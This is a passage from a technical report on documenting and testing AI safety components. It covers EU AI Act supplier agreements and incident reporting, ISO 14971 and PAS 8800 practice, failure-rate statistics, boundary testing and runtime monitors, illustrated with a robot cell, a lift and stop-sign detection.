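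### The agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) covers companies that supply AI systems, models, tools, services, components or processes for use in a high-risk system. The provider and the supplier must specify in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaching this requirement can lead to the same fines as breaching Article 25(2). The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, free of charge.

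Unlike Article 25(2), this paragraph does not mention failure modes, so a provider should name them in the agreement, along with the conditions that trigger them and the test results. The agreement should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, an update could change how often the model misses people while the product in the lift or factory looks the same.

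Article 25(4) also has no exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses. On a literal reading, such a supplier could owe no cooperation under paragraph 2 but still need an agreement under paragraph 4 if someone builds its model into a high-risk system. Requiring a supplier to help with a use it has forbidden would be strange, so the Commission's guidelines need to settle whether paragraph 4 applies in this case.

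Free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models are exempt from the written-agreement requirement. A lift maker that downloads a small open-source person detector gets no agreement and has to do its own investigation of the detector. For an open general-purpose model, the law appears to require a written agreement even though the publisher may not know who has downloaded the model. Standard licence terms might solve this, but it is unclear from the text whether they would be enough.

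### The medical risk file

Medical device makers already keep a record that connects each hazard to what they did about it. The international standard ISO 14971 (2019) calls it the risk management file. For every hazard, a reader must be able to trace the risk analysis, the risk evaluation, the control measures, the proof that those measures work, and the judgement on the remaining risk. The records can be in different places, as long as the file refers to them.

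The standard distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard. Manufacturers often estimate the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and the probability that it then causes harm. If software recommends a dangerous insulin dose in one of 1,000 cases and nurses miss half of these errors, a patient receives such a dose in one of 2,000 cases. If one in ten of those patients suffers harm, the overall probability of harm is one in 20,000.

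If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use them to judge the risk. This avoids guessing occurrence ratings, which can make an FMEA misleading.

TIR34971 (2023), guidance from the American medical device association AAMI, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps that standard's process and adds examples of AI-related hazards, such as unrepresentative data, excessive trust in the output and changes in behaviour when a system continues to learn.

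In draft guidance on AI-enabled device software from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers submit a risk management file and describe the model, its data, its validation and their plans for monitoring performance. It also asked them to consider the risk that users misunderstand information or do not receive it. For the public summary, the FDA suggested a model card, which is a short standard description of a model's purpose, performance and limitations.

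The FDA can also approve certain future changes to a model in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their effects. Annex IV has a similar entry for changes that the provider determines in advance. In both systems, readers can infer little about the new version from a failure rate measured on the old one unless the manufacturer or provider repeats the test.

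Article 11 allows an EU device maker to keep a single set of documents for both the AI Act and the product law. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit where product law already gives equal or better protection. Medical devices are a good candidate for limits on the risk management duties because of the traceability in ISO 14971. That traceability does not justify exempting them from Article 25, since a device maker that buys a model also depends on what its supplier discloses.

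### The assurance argument for vehicles

PAS 8800 requires car makers to provide an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence shows that an AI system is safe enough. ISO chose this approach because AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for one detailed set of requirements to fit them all. Car makers build a separate argument for each project and re-evaluate it periodically while the vehicles are in use.

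Hawkins builds one for the car that has to recognise stop signs. In simplified form, it has six steps:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets the number of stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers turn this into a requirement for the model, which must detect a sign in the correct location in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
3. They combine this with requirements on false detections and position, and set a minimum of 0.90 for a single score, mean average precision. The model has to reach it across defined ranges of rain, fog, glare, light and damage to signs.
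4. They specify the training data and check whether their images meet the specification.
5. They record which candidate model they chose and why.
6. People who did not develop the model prepare a separate dataset to verify it.

A reviewer can question each step. The score of 0.90 combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, so a model with fewer false detections could miss more signs and still pass. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. Annex IV's item on whether the metrics suit the system serves the same purpose.

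The images in the example come from Germany, but the car will drive in the UK, so the engineers remove signs that British roads do not have. A reviewer could still ask whether the model depends on where a sign appears in the image, because Germans drive on the right and the British on the left. A list of datasets might contain the same facts, but the argument makes it easier to see which safety claim depends on them.

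A written argument can still be unclear. One requirement in the example is that, where there is no stop sign, the model shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the model must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. But the wording could also allow false detections in 98% of frames, so a supplier and a car maker could both sign this requirement and expect very different systems.

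PAS 8800 also requires a list of known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur. In Hawkins's example, tests show that the chosen model meets the required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used. Engineers who design the rest of the vehicle need to know this limit so they can make the car slow down or stop relying on the camera in thicker fog. The AI Act's technical file is mainly for authorities, who usually can't make such changes.

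The three approaches complement each other well. Annex IV lists the topics a provider should cover, ISO 14971 links each hazard to a tested measure, and the assurance argument explains why the measures are enough. The argument is the easiest of the three to write persuasively on weak evidence, because the people writing it usually want the product to pass. A reviewer from outside the project should try to disprove it before the company relies on it.

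### A model entry for the robot cell

A single entry can combine the most useful parts of these approaches. This one is for the illustrative robot cell after the builder has added a light curtain. All the figures are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The model outputs "no person" while someone is in the cell |
| Triggering conditions | The person crouches behind a pallet that hides more than half of their body |
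| Measured rate | 3 misses in 300 staged entries, or 1% (95% confidence interval: 0.2% to 2.9%) |
| Effect | The arm keeps moving and can crush a hand or skull |
| Safeguard | A light curtain with its own controller, rated PL e; tests confirm that a crouching person breaks the beams |
| Remaining risk | The arm fails to stop in up to 1.3 of 100,000 such entries, mainly because both systems are in maintenance mode |
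| Owner | The robot builder's head of machine vision |
| Model version | Version 3.2, tested with the camera and lens used in the cell |
| Review | After a change of model, camera or pallet; after any curtain stop while the model outputs "no person"; otherwise every 12 months |

If one person per shift crouches behind a pallet, a 1% miss rate means one miss in 100 shifts, but the confidence interval runs from one in about 480 shifts to one in 35. The engineer should assume one in 35 until there is more data. The interval may itself be too narrow if the same five workers staged all 300 entries, because a model that detects one of them once will probably detect that person again.

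The estimate of the remaining risk uses the upper end of the interval, 2.9%. The curtain fails on 1 entry in 10,000, as in the earlier fault tree, and 2.9% of those failures is about 0.3 entries in 100,000. Technicians leave both systems in maintenance mode on another 1 entry in 100,000. The record therefore shows that a better model would hardly reduce the remaining risk. A lock that prevents the arm from running at full speed in maintenance mode would reduce it far more.

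The curtain also makes the log useful. Each time the curtain stops the arm while the model outputs "no person", the system can log a possible miss and save the image. Some of these stops will have other causes, such as a falling box, so someone has to review the images. At the measured rate, this type of miss would cause only about one review every 100 shifts.

The owner must be someone who can order a new test or stop deliveries. Without an owner, a review trigger may only produce a message that no one reads. The factory needs its own short version of the entry so that workers know not to crouch behind pallets while the arm is on and supervisors know whom to call if the curtain detects someone the model missed.

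### What published records leave out

The full risk files of medical devices are confidential, but the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears or approves. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), a study in *Nature Medicine*, examined the summaries of 130 AI devices. For 126 devices, the reported tests used only previously collected data. The summaries of 59 devices did not give the test sample size, and the median for the other 71 was 300 cases.

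Even if a device makes no errors in a sample of 300 cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Readers can work this out only if they know the sample size, which the other 59 summaries omit.

A larger review, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), covered 692 devices. It found that 46.1% of the device summaries gave detailed performance study results. Only 3.6% reported participants' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give their ages. A children's hospital would often be unable to tell from the summary whether a device had been tested on children.

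Both studies examined public summaries, so they do not show that the manufacturers lacked the missing information or withheld it from the FDA. The approvals they cover also predate the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. But a hospital comparing products before buying may have little information beyond these summaries. The results suggest that a general duty to describe performance produces very uneven records, which is a good reason to use a fixed form with fields for the sample size and tested conditions.

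### Small firms, trade secrets and paperwork

Smaller companies may provide the contents of Annex IV on a simplified form from the Commission, which notified bodies must accept. The July amendments extended this option from small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, known as small mid-caps. The form simplifies how a company presents the information, but the documents must still demonstrate that the system complies. A robot arm from a company with 20 employees can crush a hand just as badly as one from a large manufacturer, so the form should keep separate fields for failure modes, conditions and measured rates. A small firm can save effort on descriptions of its organisation or software tools without making the product more dangerous.

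Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit who receives the details of a failure record, but not to leave a new provider unaware of a dangerous failure mode. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets when a first provider shares information under Article 25(2), and authorities must keep what they receive confidential. A lift maker can learn that a model misses one small child in 200 without seeing the model's parameters or training images. Suppliers have a better case for withholding a detailed list of inputs that fool the model, because an attacker could use it. They can give that list to the lift maker's engineers under a confidentiality agreement and put a general warning in the instructions.

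Companies can produce all these documents without making anything safer, which is the most serious objection to requiring them. Younus and colleagues report that many companies treat FMEA as a compliance exercise, and writing a long technical file takes time that engineers could spend on testing. The AI Act increases this risk where it requires descriptions but not failure rates. However, some entries can't be completed without safety work. An engineer who has to fill in a measured rate needs to run a test, and one who has to name a safeguard may discover that there isn't one. An auditor could check whether this happens by choosing a few entries at random and asking what the company changed because of them.

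## Testing outputs at the edge of safe operation

A failure rate is of little use unless engineers measure it under conditions where failures are likely. A detector can find every upright worker in a bright hall and still miss someone crouching in dim light. Engineers therefore look for the output boundary, the limit beyond which an output's value, rate of change, timing or confidence is no longer safe to act on. They concentrate their tests on both sides of that boundary.

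### From the hazard to the limit

Engineers first calculate from the hazard how large an error the machine can tolerate, and use the result to set a limit on the output. They then test just inside the limit, where the machine should keep working, and just outside it, where it should go to its safe state. They repeat these tests at the edge of the operating domain, for example in the dimmest light the machine is allowed to run in.

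In the illustrative robot cell, the limit on delay follows from the distance to the arm. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition of the standard:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time the whole system takes to respond. The last two terms are allowances, such as for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it. K is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm.

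Suppose the watched area begins 1.2 metres from the furthest point the arm can reach, and the allowances come to 0.24 metres. The arm must then stop before a person has walked 0.96 metres, which takes 0.6 seconds. The cell takes 0.5 seconds to stop the arm, during which the person walks 0.8 metres, so it has 0.1 seconds to spare. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds would add 0.32 metres, and the person could touch the moving arm with an outstretched hand.

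The builder can now divide the 0.6 seconds among the parts. The three images that the controller waits for take 0.15 seconds and the brakes take 0.25, which leaves 0.2 seconds for the model. If the model also reports how far away a person is, the builder can set further limits:

| Limit on the output | Test just inside | Test just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: at most 0.2 seconds | 0.19 seconds: the arm stops in time | 0.21 seconds: the controller has already stopped the arm without waiting |
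| Distance: at least 1.2 metres | 1.21 metres: the arm keeps running | 1.19 metres: the arm stops |
| Change in distance: at most 0.08 metres between images | 0.07 metres: the controller accepts the value | 0.09 metres: the controller treats the value as an error and stops the arm |
| Confidence in "no person": at least 99% | 99.1%: the arm keeps running | 98.9%: the arm stops |

The 0.08 metres is how far a person walks in the 0.05 seconds between two images. The confidence limit has no such physical basis, so the builder has to set it by checking how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

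The formula must use the longest response time, not the average. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the worst measured stopping time, because a humanoid's balance and stride affect how fast it can stop. The paper also adds the robot's speed to the person's, since both can walk towards the boundary.

Other limits are based on how a movement affects people or goods nearby. In an example from Khlaaf, an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit for a small delivery vehicle that learns by trial and error. Its hazard study found a substantial risk to the goods after a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, so the vehicle must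 spend no longer than 20 steps in one. This limit leaves no margin, and it omits the word "total", so a vehicle that spends 15 steps in each of two zones could pass the test.

### What the standards require

Standards seldom use the term "output boundary testing", but several require parts of it. PAS 8800 comes closest. According to Hawkins, developers must derive test cases for an AI component using a suitable combination of methods from ISO 26262, which include boundary value analysis. Every test case needs pass and fail criteria. Developers must also list known insufficiencies, and they can hardly complete that list without looking for the edge of the operating domain.

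ISO 21448 requires engineers to evaluate how the system responds to conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers break an overall criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

Some industrial robots slow down or stop as people approach. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218, now has the distance formulas for these robots in a normative annex, so a builder who claims to follow the standard has to apply them. The AI Act only implies boundary testing. It requires tests against thresholds set in advance, but a provider can meet that requirement without testing on both sides of a threshold.

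### From a stop sign to a component test

Hawkins's stop-sign detector, which BSI published as a worked example of PAS 8800, applies these steps to a trained model. The model must detect a stop sign at 80 metres so that the car can stop comfortably from its highest speed, even with its worst braking on a bad road. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because the car might otherwise brake for a sign that applies to another road.

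The model draws boxes on an image, so the component test cannot use metres directly. The engineers compare each box with the correct one by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box is the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, the result is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. Position errors affect the mean average precision, which has to reach 0.90, by reducing this overlap.

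Hawkins asks the engineers to show that any box that fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre requirement. The safety argument depends on the reverse, that any box more than 1.2 metres off also fails the overlap test. Otherwise, a misplaced sign could pass.

The model has to reach the score across six features of the operating domain. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every combination that can occur. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If the images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30, which is less than one for each type of sign.

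The model's verifiers therefore add images at the extremes of each range. They also add combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Where they have no real images of a condition, they alter existing images. They find the model's haze limit of 0.5 by adding artificial haze until the score drops too low. But a car cannot measure haze on an image-processing scale, so the vehicle's engineers would have to convert the limit into metres of visibility and check that real fog affects the model in the same way as artificial haze.

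Hawkins does not show how a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles leads to the requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* contains such a calculation, for an aircraft system that warns the crew about "No Entry" signs on the ground. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking. The system has to recognise a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. In that time, the model processes 12 images, and the system reports a sign if the model detects it in at least six of them.

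The safety target allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If the model misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses is

Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.00005, for i = 7 to 12

This is one in 20,000, which meets the target. The highest miss rate per image that still meets it is about 12.4%.

However, successive images of one sign are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose one sign in ten is so dirty that the model misses it in every image but always detects the others. The miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system fails to report one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. The calculation helps set a requirement, but the final test has to count whole approaches to a sign rather than individual images.

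### How many tests without a failure

If the true probability of failure is p, a system passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below p, engineers need enough tests to bring this down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, n is about 3/p. In the robot cell, with 20 entries per shift, this gives:

| Claim | Needed without a failure | Time |
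|---|---|---|
| The model misses fewer than 1 person in 100 | 299 entries | 15 shifts |
| The model misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 | 2,995 entries | 150 shifts |
| Fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours | About 30 million hours | 3,400 years of continuous operation |

A thousand identical cells running around the clock would take almost three and a half years to test the last claim, and the builder could not change the model during that time. Testing alone therefore cannot support the highest grades, such as PL e.

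Even the estimate of 150 shifts is optimistic, because it assumes no misses. A single miss raises the number of entries needed from 2,995 to about 4,740. A model that misses one person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 entries without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore chooses the number of tests to limit both the risk of accepting a system that is too dangerous and the risk of rejecting one that is good enough.

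A test without failures also doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the estimate (f + 1)/(n + 2), where f is the number of failures in n trials. After 2,995 entries without a miss, this gives about 0.03%. The estimate assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before the test. With 95% confidence, the builder can only rule out failure rates above 0.1%, which is three times the estimate.

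Analysis can replace some testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a claim of less than one failure in a billion runs needs about three billion runs without a failure. But if engineers can prove that a program works for most inputs, they only have to sample the rest. If the unproved inputs occur once in a million runs, the claim holds as long as fewer than one in 1,000 of them fail, and about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support that. This works for fixed-rule software such as a light curtain's controller, but it is much harder for a model that detects people, which has no complete specification.

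The formula also assumes independent tests, and large datasets often contain fewer of these than they seem to. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used two public collections of driving recordings to study detectors that find cars with laser scanners. They chose an uncertainty threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept wrong detections rare enough in another, such as rain. When they counted each frame as a separate test, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a clear answer. When they counted each recording once, because its frames show the same road and cars, only 5 did. One collection had 150 recordings for this purpose, fewer than the 299 needed for a limit of 1%.

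In the robot cell, the builder should likewise count entries instead of images, and many different people should make them.

### Searching for dangerous inputs

Most random tests cover easy situations. To find weaknesses, engineers deliberately choose harder ones, most simply by combining conditions. They can test every pair of levels from different features at least once, instead of testing all 1,728 combinations of Hawkins's features. This takes at least 16 tests, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs of levels. It can reveal a failure that occurs only in fog and low light, but it may miss one that also requires a partly hidden sign.

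Systematic perturbation means starting from a case that works and changing it step by step. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this to successful movements of robot arms. The software shifted a movement, sped it up, delayed one arm or pushed the gripper deeper towards the table. It then carried out the changed movement, mostly in simulation, and recorded whether the arm hit or dropped something. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 of them risky. The benchmark includes 101 pairs of movements, each pair starting from the same scene, so a monitor cannot score well by only judging whether the scene looks dangerous.

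Search-based testing automates the choice of the next test. In the robot cell, a program could simulate a worker's entry, measure how much distance remained when the arm stopped, and then vary the worker's posture, clothing and lighting in the entries that came closest to an injury. Full simulations are slow, so *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict which situations will cause failures and checks the predictions in the full simulator. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the hardest value of each condition, on the assumption that failure-causing inputs lie close together. This assumption is plausible for darkness, but less so for an unusual combination of clothing and posture.

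*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compared guided search with simpler methods. In one case study with GPT-4o, a guided search method called STELLAR found 152 failures, random tests found 103, and tests of combinations of conditions found 97. Testing combinations systematically can therefore find fewer failures than random testing. Guided search found significantly more failures in most of the 18 configurations, though in another case study it did so for only one of the models. These systems produce text, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to robots.

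Engineers cannot use the results of a search to calculate a failure rate. If a search finds 50 failures in 1,000 simulations, that does not mean the system fails 5% of the time in normal use, because the search was designed to find failures. *Where World Models Break* (2026) states this limit for its own search. It also repeats selected tests with new random settings and slightly different inputs, to rule out flukes. A team should add the failures that recur in such repeat tests to its FMEA and estimate their frequency separately, from a random sample of realistic conditions.

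### Monitors that clip or reject outputs

Engineers can also enforce a limit during operation with a runtime monitor that works like the safeguard in the guarded route. The monitor either clips an output, reducing it to a permitted value, or rejects it and brings the machine to a safe state.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a standard rule for clipping the speed at which a robot arm approaches a person:

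v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Here d is the distance between the person and the arm, v_h is the person's speed (1.6 metres per second), a is the arm's braking rate (2.5 metres per second squared), T is its reaction time (0.15 seconds) and C is a safety margin (0.25 metres). With these values, which come from the paper, the arm may approach at 1.41 metres per second from 2 metres away and at 0.75 metres per second from 1.2 metres away, but it must be stationary at 0.49 metres.

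This rule can greatly reduce how much work the arm completes. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, the arm completed only 41 laps of its task. A more elaborate controller, which predicts the person's movement and lets the arm leave its path slightly, completed 789. Parma and colleagues conclude that their approach mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on a real arm does not support this. At times the predicted distance was below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because it could not reverse quickly enough. They suggest a larger margin, which would eliminate some of the extra laps.

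False stops can be frequent even when errors are rare. At 20 images per second, the robot cell's model checks about 500,000 images in the seven hours of a shift when nobody is there. If it falsely detects a person in one image in 10,000, and one detection is enough to stop the arm, the arm stops about 50 times per shift. Requiring detections in three consecutive images prevents most of these stops if the errors are isolated. But this delays a necessary stop by 0.1 seconds, during which a person walks 0.16 metres, and it does not prevent false stops caused by a jacket that looks like a person in every image.

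*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sets a mathematical limit on false alarms. The monitor tracks a danger score that should not rise on average if the system's safety calculation is correct. Each unexpected rise adds evidence against the calculation, and the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 1/α, which keeps the probability of a false alarm in any one run to at most α. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20, and a cell that treats each shift as one run would have a false alarm in at most one shift in 20 on average. The alarm means that the safety calculation no longer fits the machine, not that a collision is about to happen, so the monitor suits gradual changes such as worn brakes better than a person walking in.

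*RESCUE* (2026) stresses that an alarm is useful only if the machine can still prevent the harm. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor together with the response it triggers. In the robot cell, a correct alarm that stops the arm 0.7 seconds after someone enters is too late. The monitor in *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) can respond in four ways: continue, slow down, make a protective stop, or make an emergency stop. The paper proves that the monitor follows its rules, but engineers still have to show that the thresholds are right for each installation.

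A monitor can itself be a trained model. Shan and colleagues' monitor predicts the result of each short movement and rejects those that look risky. After a rejection, the arm retreats, and in simulation three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop. On tasks from its training, the monitor cut hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering the success rate. On a real arm, it reduced staged hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 trials. These reductions, by factors of 2.5 and about 7, are smaller than the factor of ten between one SIL and the next. The monitor also needs the same kind of evidence as the model it supervises.

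Rejecting an output is safe only if the machine then acts as if the hazard is present. Patel and Jung's monitor discards uncertain detections of cars. In cases where a limit set under one condition kept wrong detections to 1% under another, the monitor retained at most 29% of the correct detections. The vehicle's planning software would not receive the rest, even though each was a detection of a real car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit on missed objects. In the robot cell, the controller should reject an uncertain "no person" and stop the arm, but never discard an uncertain "person".

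Better data about people's movements can reduce false stops without weakening the safety limit. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied two working factory cells. A large protective field lets the arm move fast, but people just walking past keep stopping it. A smaller field causes fewer stops but usually forces the arm to move more slowly. The researchers recorded where people walked over several shifts, replayed the recordings against different fields and counted the stops each would have caused. In one cell, this let them reduce the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. No other companies joined the trial, partly because any change to an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment.

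### Whether tests near the limit are worth the effort

The main reason to test near a limit is that behaviour can change abruptly there. Tests in good light with time to spare would not reveal these changes. A detector compares its confidence with a threshold, so a slightly darker image can change the output from "person" to "no person". The consequences can also change suddenly, because a few hundredths of a second can separate a near miss from a crushed hand.

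Averages are also a poor guide to rare conditions. Patel and Jung chose one limit on the uncertainty score in clear weather. With that limit, 9% of the accepted detections were wrong on average, just within the 10% they allowed. In rain, for which the limit had not been set, 17% were wrong. Yet a common measure of how well the score separates right from wrong detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so an engineer who checked only that measure would have missed the problem. The rain data came from only 24 recordings, which also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

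The boundary of safe operation can be defined by physical conditions that a sensor can measure, such as brightness or distance. Defining it by the images themselves is impractical, because even a small camera image of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 300,000 pixels, and two almost identical images can lead to different outputs. In the robot cell, the builder could set the minimum brightness at twice the level where the model begins to miss people. The margin has to be generous because brightness only approximates the boundary, and two equally bright scenes can differ in other ways that affect the model's output.

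The lack of independent test cases is a weaker objection, since it is mainly a matter of cost. Engineers can calculate the minimum number of separate recordings before they start and can record rare conditions more often than these occur in use. They then have to weight the results by how common each condition is in use when they estimate the overall failure rate.

The hardest objection to answer is that a new version of the model can miss people in different situations, so the 150 shifts of testing would have to start again. Replaying recorded entries through the new version takes much less time, but after several versions the developers will have adapted the model to those recordings and will need new ones. Earlier evidence can still be useful. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reviews methods that combine it with new tests and draw the most pessimistic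 conclusion the data allow.

The limits often stay valid when the model changes. The 0.2-second limit in the robot cell depends on walking speed, distance, the camera and the brakes, so retraining the model does not change it. Tests of how the controller reacts to a late or implausible output also remain valid as long as the controller and brakes do not change. A builder with a limited budget should therefore put these limits in place first, then repeat the model's accuracy tests for every new version.

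## Reporting incidents

Even thorough testing before sale misses some rare or strange failures. Suppose the illustrative robot cell has a flaw that lets the arm hit someone once in 100,000 entries. The builder's 2,995 test entries would have only a 3% chance of revealing it. A factory with 5,000 entries a year would see it about once in 20 years and might dismiss it as bad luck. Across 1,000 such factories using the same model, an arm would hit someone about once a week. Only an organisation that collects reports from many factories can recognise the pattern and warn the rest.

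Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo driverless taxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo changed the software and recalled the old version, which ran on 444 vehicles.

A company has reasons not to report an incident. A report can reduce its sales, lead to a recall and give evidence to an injured person's lawyer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. This is the main argument for compulsory reporting.

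### Who reports under the AI Act, and by when

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

| Harm | Latest date for the report |
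|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The 2-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. All the limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission immediately.

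The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets many of these terms. It counts a misclassification as a possible incident, so an output insufficiency can be reportable even if nothing is broken. Serious harm to health includes any condition that requires a hospital stay and any temporary impairment of a part of the body. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

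The guidance still seems to be a draft as of early December 2026. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September of that year and took comments until 7 November. The draft has blanks where it should explain, for example, when a provider has to involve a notified body. It also treats machinery as covered, but the July 2026 amendments changed that.

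In the earlier example of a lift with an AI door control, suppose the doors close on a small child and break the child's arm. The injury is serious, so the lift maker has to report it within 15 days. Under the draft, the building's owner, as the deployer, has 24 hours to tell the lift maker, and must also inform the importer or distributor and the authority. If the lift maker does not answer within 24 hours, the owner takes over its reporting duties. If the child is only bruised, nobody has to report anything, even though the model made the same error.

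### When a person acts on wrong advice

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to advisory systems. In the European Commission's example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision because of it, and the patient is harmed. The AI's error counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened in that form without the error. A provider therefore cannot avoid a report just because the physician made the final decision.

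This test is difficult to apply to a single patient. In the experiment with respiratory patients described earlier, clinicians decided wrongly in 38% of cases without AI and in 50% when they saw scores flagged as harmful. If those scores never corrected a decision, the AI caused 12 of every 50 wrong decisions, or 24%. Any given wrong decision would therefore probably have happened without the AI. A provider that reported only when the AI was the more probable cause might never report, even though its product had raised the number of wrong decisions by almost a third.

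Under Article 73, a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough to require a report. The draft guidance is less clear because it treats "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as the same standard. The final guidance should choose the lower one, "reasonably likely", or providers will rarely report incidents involving advisory systems.

The Commission also excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. This exclusion seems unlikely to cover a physician who trusted a wrong image analysis, though a provider could argue that it does. Such an error is hard to call unexpected, because experiments show that over-reliance is common and the Act requires providers to plan for automation bias.

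The Commission's example would usually not lead to a report under Article 73, because software that analyses images for diagnosis is normally a medical device, and separate rules cover harm to patients from medical devices. The Commission's reasoning matters more for other advisory systems, such as one that ranks emergency calls. If the system rates a heart attack as minor and the dispatcher sends the ambulance too late, the provider can't avoid reporting the incident by blaming the dispatcher.

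### Fixing the system without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, it must not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission applies this rule broadly, and its examples of such alterations include updating software, replacing hardware, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

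The lift maker can still correct a dangerous model quickly, because the article requires it to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission. It can save the model, the camera images and the logs, send a short notice and install a correction on the same day. If that takes too long, it can tell building owners to take the lifts out of service, which protects children without changing the software.

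A model that runs on a supplier's servers is harder to preserve. The supplier may replace it in a routine update before the lift maker hears about the accident, and nobody can then test how the old version would have judged the same images. The lift maker should require its supplier to keep every version that was in use, along with its settings.

### What Article 73 leaves out

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the July amendments did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the reporting duty probably covers no systems. A court seems unlikely to uphold a fine on the argument that the duty already covers systems that would qualify as high-risk, because providers would have to classify their systems under rules that do not yet apply.

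Even after that, unchanged older systems remain exempt. These systems will account for most use at first, so authorities will receive the least information about the products that most people encounter.

Other gaps are permanent, or at least have no end date in the Act:

| AI system | Reports under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Safety components of lifts, toys and gas appliances | All serious incidents |
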